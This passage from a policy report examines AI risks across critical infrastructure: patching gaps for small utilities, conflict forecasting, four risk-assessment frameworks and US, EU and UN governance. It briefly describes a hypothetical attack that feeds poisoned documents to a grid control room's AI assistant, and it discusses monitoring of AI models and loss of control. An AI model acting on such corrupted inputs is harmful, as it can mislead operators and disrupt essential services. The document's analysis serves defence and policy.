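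Small organisations are the least able to keep up. Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, argues that free tools will not help a rural water utility or a small clinic that has nobody to run them. The paper cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a cyber resilience programme as those working alone. Completing a programme does not show that a utility could withstand an attack, but the result suggests that these organisations lack people more than software.

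The help on offer is modest. Anthropic has promised up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments (StateScoop, *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*). The White House and South Carolina are testing protection for rural hospitals (Salivio, 2026, *White House backs cyber pilot to shield rural hospitals*). A volunteer group, DEF CON Franklin, plans to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. It is seeking charitable grants, but its founder thinks the federal government will eventually have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) describes a 100-day effort for operators of water, power and emergency care, and says most of the fixes come from engineering. For instance, a valve that staff can turn by hand works even if no one has patched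 the controller.

Poorer countries face the same shortage and also have less say over who gets the strongest models. In June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* noted that British and European institutions had received or been offered access to such models, while most other governments had not. That month Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A few weeks later the US government allowed the release of a newer version, Mythos 5, only to selected American organisations (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). By the autumn, independent researchers and open-source maintainers could apply to Anthropic for a basic level of access.

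Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that it is still a "huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit. She also asks whether AI companies should decide who joins partnerships like Glasswing. Countries outside these partnerships can still use repaired open-source code and the DARPA contest's systems, which are fairly cheap to run and free for anyone to download, including attackers.

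### A repair that raises someone else's risk

Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. In August 2026 the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, published a security notice. Four days later an attacker began building tools to exploit the flaw and broke into a victim's system in under four hours. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that investigators eventually identified 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries.

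The same patch can help one sector and harm another. In an invented example, a cloud company and a small electricity utility run the same program, which has a flaw that few people know about. Each has a 2% chance per year of a break-in. Then AI finds the flaw and the program's maker publishes a patch. From that day, attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of breaking into any system that lacks the patch. The cloud company installs it within a day. The utility takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's data.

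| System | Chance of a break-in that year, flaw unpublished | Chance after the patch comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, patched in 1 day | 2% | 0.1% |
| Utility, patched in 20 days | 2% | 2% |
| Utility, patched in 43 days | 2% | 4.2% |
| Utility with equipment it can't patch | 2% | 31% |

The patch almost removes the cloud company's risk but doubles the utility's in the first year. Installing it also ends the 2% risk that the hidden flaw would have posed to the utility every year. The utility therefore breaks even after a little over two years, but only if it can install the patch.

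The example is a better argument for helping slow organisations before the patch comes out than for keeping flaws secret. Attackers have AI as well, and if the hidden flaw carried a 5% risk, the utility would be better off with the patch in the first year even if it took 43 days to install. One way to help slow organisations is to agree on temporary restrictions in advance, as Eurasia Review recommends, such as cutting off remote access to a vulnerable system on the day the notice appears. If that halved the utility's daily risk, its chance of a break-in during the 43 days would fall back to about 2%.

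### Forecasting violence and monitoring ceasefires

A reliable forecast of violence would help many people besides soldiers. Aid agencies could move food before roads closed, and a utility could stock spare parts. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of these forecasts because new outbreaks are rare. Suppose fighting starts in 5 of 150 peaceful countries in a year. Always predicting peace would be right 97% of the time but would give no warning. A model that flags 20 countries and catches 4 of the 5 outbreaks is right only 89% of the time, but it is much more useful. A fair evaluation would report how many outbreaks a model caught and how many of its alarms were false. It would also leave out wars already under way, since predicting that they will continue is easy.

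The benefit depends on someone acting on the model's warnings. If war was coming in four of the 20 countries, and mediators visit all 20 and succeed in one of those four, they prevent one war. Almost anyone would agree that this is worth 20 visits. But the model then looks less accurate, because the prevented war counts as a false alarm.

People often fail to act on warnings, as in the simulated flood and, by some accounts, before the Minab school strike. A forecast of violence can also do harm if an army responds by moving troops to the border, since the neighbour may take this as preparation for an attack.

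AI may help most in monitoring a ceasefire or an arms agreement by making frequent checks practical. If one satellite pass has a 20% chance of revealing a hidden missile launcher, ten passes have an 89% chance. But with a false alarm rate of 1% per check, checking 1,000 sites ten times each would produce about 100 false alarms, and a false accusation could end a ceasefire. People therefore have to review the alarms, ideally with evidence from another source, because a government that knows how the software works can try to fool it with decoys.

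Satellite images also can't show everything, such as how badly Iran damaged the data centres in Bahrain. An agreement to limit AI training would be even harder to monitor by satellite, because a data centre looks the same whatever it is computing.

Benefits carry over most directly from one sector to another in disaster response. CSIS explains that detailed AI weather forecasts can help utilities trim trees near vulnerable lines and send out repair crews before a storm, so hospitals and phone companies get their power back sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions*, Fornabaio, Saloum and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help governments prepare for crises instead of only reacting to them, though this is a potential benefit, not a measured result. Neighbouring utilities that come to depend on the same forecast could also all be unprepared for the same storm if the forecast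 is wrong.

### Why separate assessments undercount benefits

An organisation that pays for an improvement often receives only a small part of the benefit. For example, a volunteer might need $5,000 worth of time to repair a software library. If the repair is worth $10 to each of 100,000 users, it is worth $1 million in total but perhaps nothing to the volunteer. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting gave this mismatch as one reason companies invest too little in security. They also thought that paperwork, regulation and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems held back defensive AI more than the technology did.

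The same thing happens between ministries. In the earlier example, where a grid failure can set off a military crisis, cutting the yearly chance of grid failure by one percentage point saves the energy ministry 1 and the country as a whole 3.35. Suppose an AI forecasting tool costs 3 a year, saves 1 in fuel and cuts the chance of grid failure from 2% to 1%. The ministry counts a benefit of 2 and rejects the tool, even though the benefit to the country would be 4.35.

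The tool's risks are also larger when counted across the whole country. If attackers could use the tool to cause a grid failure, raising the yearly chance of one by 0.4 percentage points, the ministry would count a loss of 0.4. The loss to the country would be 1.34, reducing the total benefit to 3.01, almost exactly what the tool costs.

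## Assessing and governing several sectors together

The energy ministry in the last example could count the full value of its forecasting tool only if somebody had estimated how blackouts affect the armed forces. A *joint assessment* of several sectors would supply such estimates. It would estimate how likely an event in one sector is after an event in another, and the cost if both happened together. It would use the same units and time period throughout, and its claims would be specific enough for later events to prove them wrong.

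Four existing methods come closest to this.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American security agencies often describe risk with a short formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means who might do harm and what they can do, vulnerability means the weak points they could use, and consequence means the damage that follows. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank the Federation of American Scientists, applies the formula to AI. The Federation held six roundtables in 2025 and 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, and more than 300 people took part in the project. The roundtables covered nuclear command, biology, cyber security, military uses of AI, very advanced AI and the connections between these subjects. None was devoted to energy.

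The project produced explanations and advice but no estimates of likelihood. The Federation sorts its policy proposals by whether they would reduce threat, vulnerability or consequence, which helps to show where a government could act. It gives the example of polio, where vaccination made people less vulnerable and the virus less of a threat, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists.

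The formula's arithmetic is unreliable, partly because attackers adapt, and the Federation warns against taking it literally. Suppose there is a 20% chance that hackers will attack either a power company or a water company next year, choosing at random. Each attack has a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack would cause a loss of 100. The formula gives each company a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, or 10 in total. The power company then improves its defences until attacks on it succeed only 10% of the time. Its risk falls to 1, and the total appears to fall to 6. But if the hackers notice and switch to the water company, its risk rises to 10 and the country is no safer, even though the energy regulator would record a success.

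Later events can't confirm or refute the Federation's account, because it contains no forecasts. Past attacks such as NotPetya appear in it as illustrations.

### CSIRO's five risk dynamics

Thapa and colleagues, who work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, started from published research. They screened 250 sources, kept 226, and coded them against 50 questions about AI in critical infrastructure. They grouped the results into five "risk dynamics":

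- new abilities for attackers and defenders
- hidden ways into a system through its data, models and suppliers
- the spread of failures between systems
- the loss of effective control
- the limited capacity of organisations to respond

The main example is the attack on a grid control room's AI assistant. In terms of the five dynamics, it is one chain of events that starts when the attacker uses AI to tailor false information and ends in a slow recovery, because the supplier and the utility have not agreed who should act. An ordinary list of attack types would divide it into data poisoning, a supplier's security failure and a deceived operator, and each might go to a different specialist. A utility could break the chain in several places, for instance by checking where documents come from or by limiting the actions the assistant can trigger.

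The spread of failures between systems matters most for a joint assessment, but it has the least evidence. Of the 226 sources, only 23 dealt with it, while 157 dealt with new abilities. These counts reflect what researchers publish, not how often such events happen. Spreading failures are also harder to study, because a laboratory can test a hacking tool fairly easily but can't safely black out a region to see what else fails.

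Thapa and colleagues call their work a synthesis of current evidence, and the control-room example is hypothetical. But utilities could test one of their proposed standards, which is to measure the time from an AI system's first unsafe action to confirmed containment. A utility could time this in a drill, change its procedures and time it again.

### Surveys of connected risks

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is based on people's judgements. Respondents to its Global Risks Perception Survey rate the severity of listed risks over several periods and identify which risks make others worse. A separate survey collects the views of business executives in 116 countries. The results are rankings and a map of perceived links between risks.

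Survey respondents put "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes tariffs and sanctions, at the top of both the immediate and the two-year lists of risks. It had risen eight places on the two-year list since the year before. They rated the link between social polarisation and false information among the strongest. They also expected economic confrontation to affect supply chains, control of important technologies and armed conflict. Engineers' maps of cables and pipes leave out links like these, so the survey is useful to people who would otherwise think only about equipment.

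Armed conflict involving states came second on the immediate list. Six weeks after the Forum published its report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. This is a weak success for the survey, because an index the Forum cites had already counted more such conflicts than at any time since the Second World War. A ranking also gives no probability, so it is hard to tell when it is wrong. The jump of eight places in one year suggests respondents may be reacting to the news. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

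A large number of respondents does not cure a mistake that they share. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of N experts is only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, 300 experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and adding another thousand would make almost no difference. This is the statistical form of groupthink. The Federation of American Scientists reduced the danger by inviting people who disagreed about what AI is and where it is heading. Carpenter and colleagues' separation of scenario writers from underwriters serves the same purpose.

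### Probabilistic assessment

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for aerospace and nuclear power. They divide a reactor into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the rates to find how likely a chain of failures is to damage the core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this method does not work directly for AI. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with every update.

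In one assessment method, assessors list a model's knowledge, its capabilities and what it has access to. They use test results and expert judgement to trace how these features could lead to harm in society. They then place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Giving risk estimates as broad ranges avoids false precision. Suppose harm requires three independent steps, each with a yearly chance of between 1% and 10%. The chance of all three is then between one in a million and one in a thousand. If the damage would be $10 billion, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $10 million a year. Reporting only the geometric midpoint of $316,000 would hide this thousandfold range. Chin avoids the problem by drawing the steps as flow charts without probabilities, but such charts can't show which path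 deserves the most money.

Estimates of the rarest disasters cannot be checked against a record, but estimates of more frequent events can. If an assessor had estimated in early 2024 that a fault would suddenly disconnect 1,000 megawatts of Virginia's data centres once every 10 to 100 years, the estimate would clearly have been wrong. This happened three times between July 2024 and July 2026. Even at a rate of once in ten years, the chance of three or more in two years is about 0.1%.

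### Why none of them ranks the dangers

| Method | Links between sectors | Likelihoods | Can events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Described in words | None | Hardly |
| Thapa and colleagues | Described, from few sources | None | Only its response-time standard |
| World Economic Forum | As respondents see them | None, only ranks | Hardly |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | If an assessor traces a path into another sector | Broad bands | Yes, for frequent events |

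None of the four assesses the sectors jointly, partly because of their breadth. The Federation's report and the CSIRO framework both support replacing old industrial controllers and testing AI assistants in control rooms, so they don't help a government that can afford only one of these to choose. GovAI's estimate of what a $100 billion blackout would require is much narrower, which is why it could show that a lower warning threshold might be more useful.

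The methods could still work in sequence. Surveys and broad frameworks can suggest which links to study. Exercises, such as the Atlantic Council's workshop on a drone attack in the Baltic, can show how officials might respond. Probabilistic assessment can then put rough numbers on the few links that have enough data. This would be slow and would need an organisation responsible for it.

### Who is responsible for a shared risk

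In the control-room example, the utility, the AI supplier, the owner of the corrupted document, the grid regulator and the national cyber agency could each expect another to act. Thapa and colleagues find that overlapping rules on safety, security, privacy and purchasing often leave it unclear who approves a model update or who may switch the model off.

Regulators of a single sector usually have expertise and legal powers. NERC, for example, can enforce standards on grid companies, although data centres are only now coming under its authority. The best examples of safe operation also come from single organisations. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. These organisations learn from small failures and let the staff closest to a problem stop work. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such habits are harder to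 maintain when an AI system is spread across many organisations and countries.

Bodies that work across sectors have a wider view but often less power. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy on AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force will consult companies that run critical infrastructure, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

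### The White House accord

Five days before that announcement, Trump and executives of six AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

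The White House set deadlines after meeting with the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

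The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six auditors could therefore measure different things, and a utility using two companies' models could not easily compare the results. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats for monitoring, so it would cover a model that broke into a power company's network but not the strain the model's data centre puts on the grid.

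Two weeks before the accord was signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards with mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The same argument applies to the accord, since a company could withdraw without legal penalty. A defender could answer that the accord will have outside auditors in place within about three months, while Congress has not yet passed a law.

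### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
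- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will control both chambers.

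A regulator for AI models could stop one flawed model from reaching a bank, a power company and an army at the same time. Sector regulators are badly placed to do this because each sees only its own users. But an AI regulator would lack the grid regulator's knowledge of substations and its power to make a utility keep staff who can run them by hand.

Congress is organised by sector. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an earlier package by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The two sponsors split it into 11 bills by subject, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A single committee on AI would be one remedy, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a House panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and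 colleagues, 2026).

### The European Union and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that sets duties for companies supplying general-purpose models. Chin notes that the code of practice for these companies lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code also counts cascading effects among the features that can make a risk systemic. This is closer to a cross-sector approach than the American accord. However, energy still appears mainly as a possible target of cyberattacks, and the Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so it largely leaves out links to the armed forces.

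National authorities could handle nearly all cyber incidents in the EU without a European response. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the EU cyber security agency's count of 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3%, affected more than one member state. However, incidents that cross borders may do far more damage than the rest.

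The UN General Assembly has created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can gather evidence and bring governments together, but they can't inspect a data centre or block a model. The World Internet Conference, which is based in China, wants a stronger global system centred on the UN. Its report also criticises export controls on technology, so American officials are unlikely to see it as neutral. The Federation of American Scientists makes a more modest proposal for channels that governments would use to share incident reports and urgent warnings, with common definitions. Governments could agree to this without giving up control of their own AI.

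### A coordinating body or stronger sector regulators

The best argument for a coordinating body is that it can notice when failures in several sectors have a common cause. Suppose each of eight sector regulators normally sees one unexplained software failure a year, and a flaw in a widely used AI model raises this to two. Each regulator has little reason for alarm, since chance alone produces two or more failures in 26% of ordinary years. A coordinating body would see 16 failures across the eight sectors instead of the usual 8, and chance alone produces 16 or more in less than 1% of ordinary years.

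This benefit comes from pooling reports, so it does not require a body that can give orders to power companies or banks. A legal duty on sector regulators to share incident reports would be enough, provided that someone combines them. The Federation recommends a national hub for reports of AI incidents and near misses, which could do this.

Agencies that share information can still disagree because each answers for a different kind of failure. A cyber agency may want a flaw repaired today, while the grid regulator wants a week of testing to avoid an outage. Someone with authority over both has to choose. There are also links between sectors that no agency is responsible for, as when the grid's rules did not cover the settings on data centres' backup equipment.

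Those who prefer strong sector regulators can reply that a central body knows less about each industry and could impose the same mistake on all of them. It might also weaken accountability, if a regulator could blame the central body for its own inaction. Van Eeten and colleagues found that cascades were short, which offers some support for this view, since two or three regulators could agree to watch the few paths that cascades usually take.

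This evidence favors leaving inspection and enforcement with sector regulators, requiring them to share incident reports, and giving a small central body the power to assign responsibility for neglected links and settle disputes between regulators. AI developers would need their own regulator, as the three bills propose, because sector regulators oversee only the companies that use the models. The central body's records would need strong protection, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses in every sector would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. It could reduce that danger by holding only summaries and leaving the technical details with the sector regulators.
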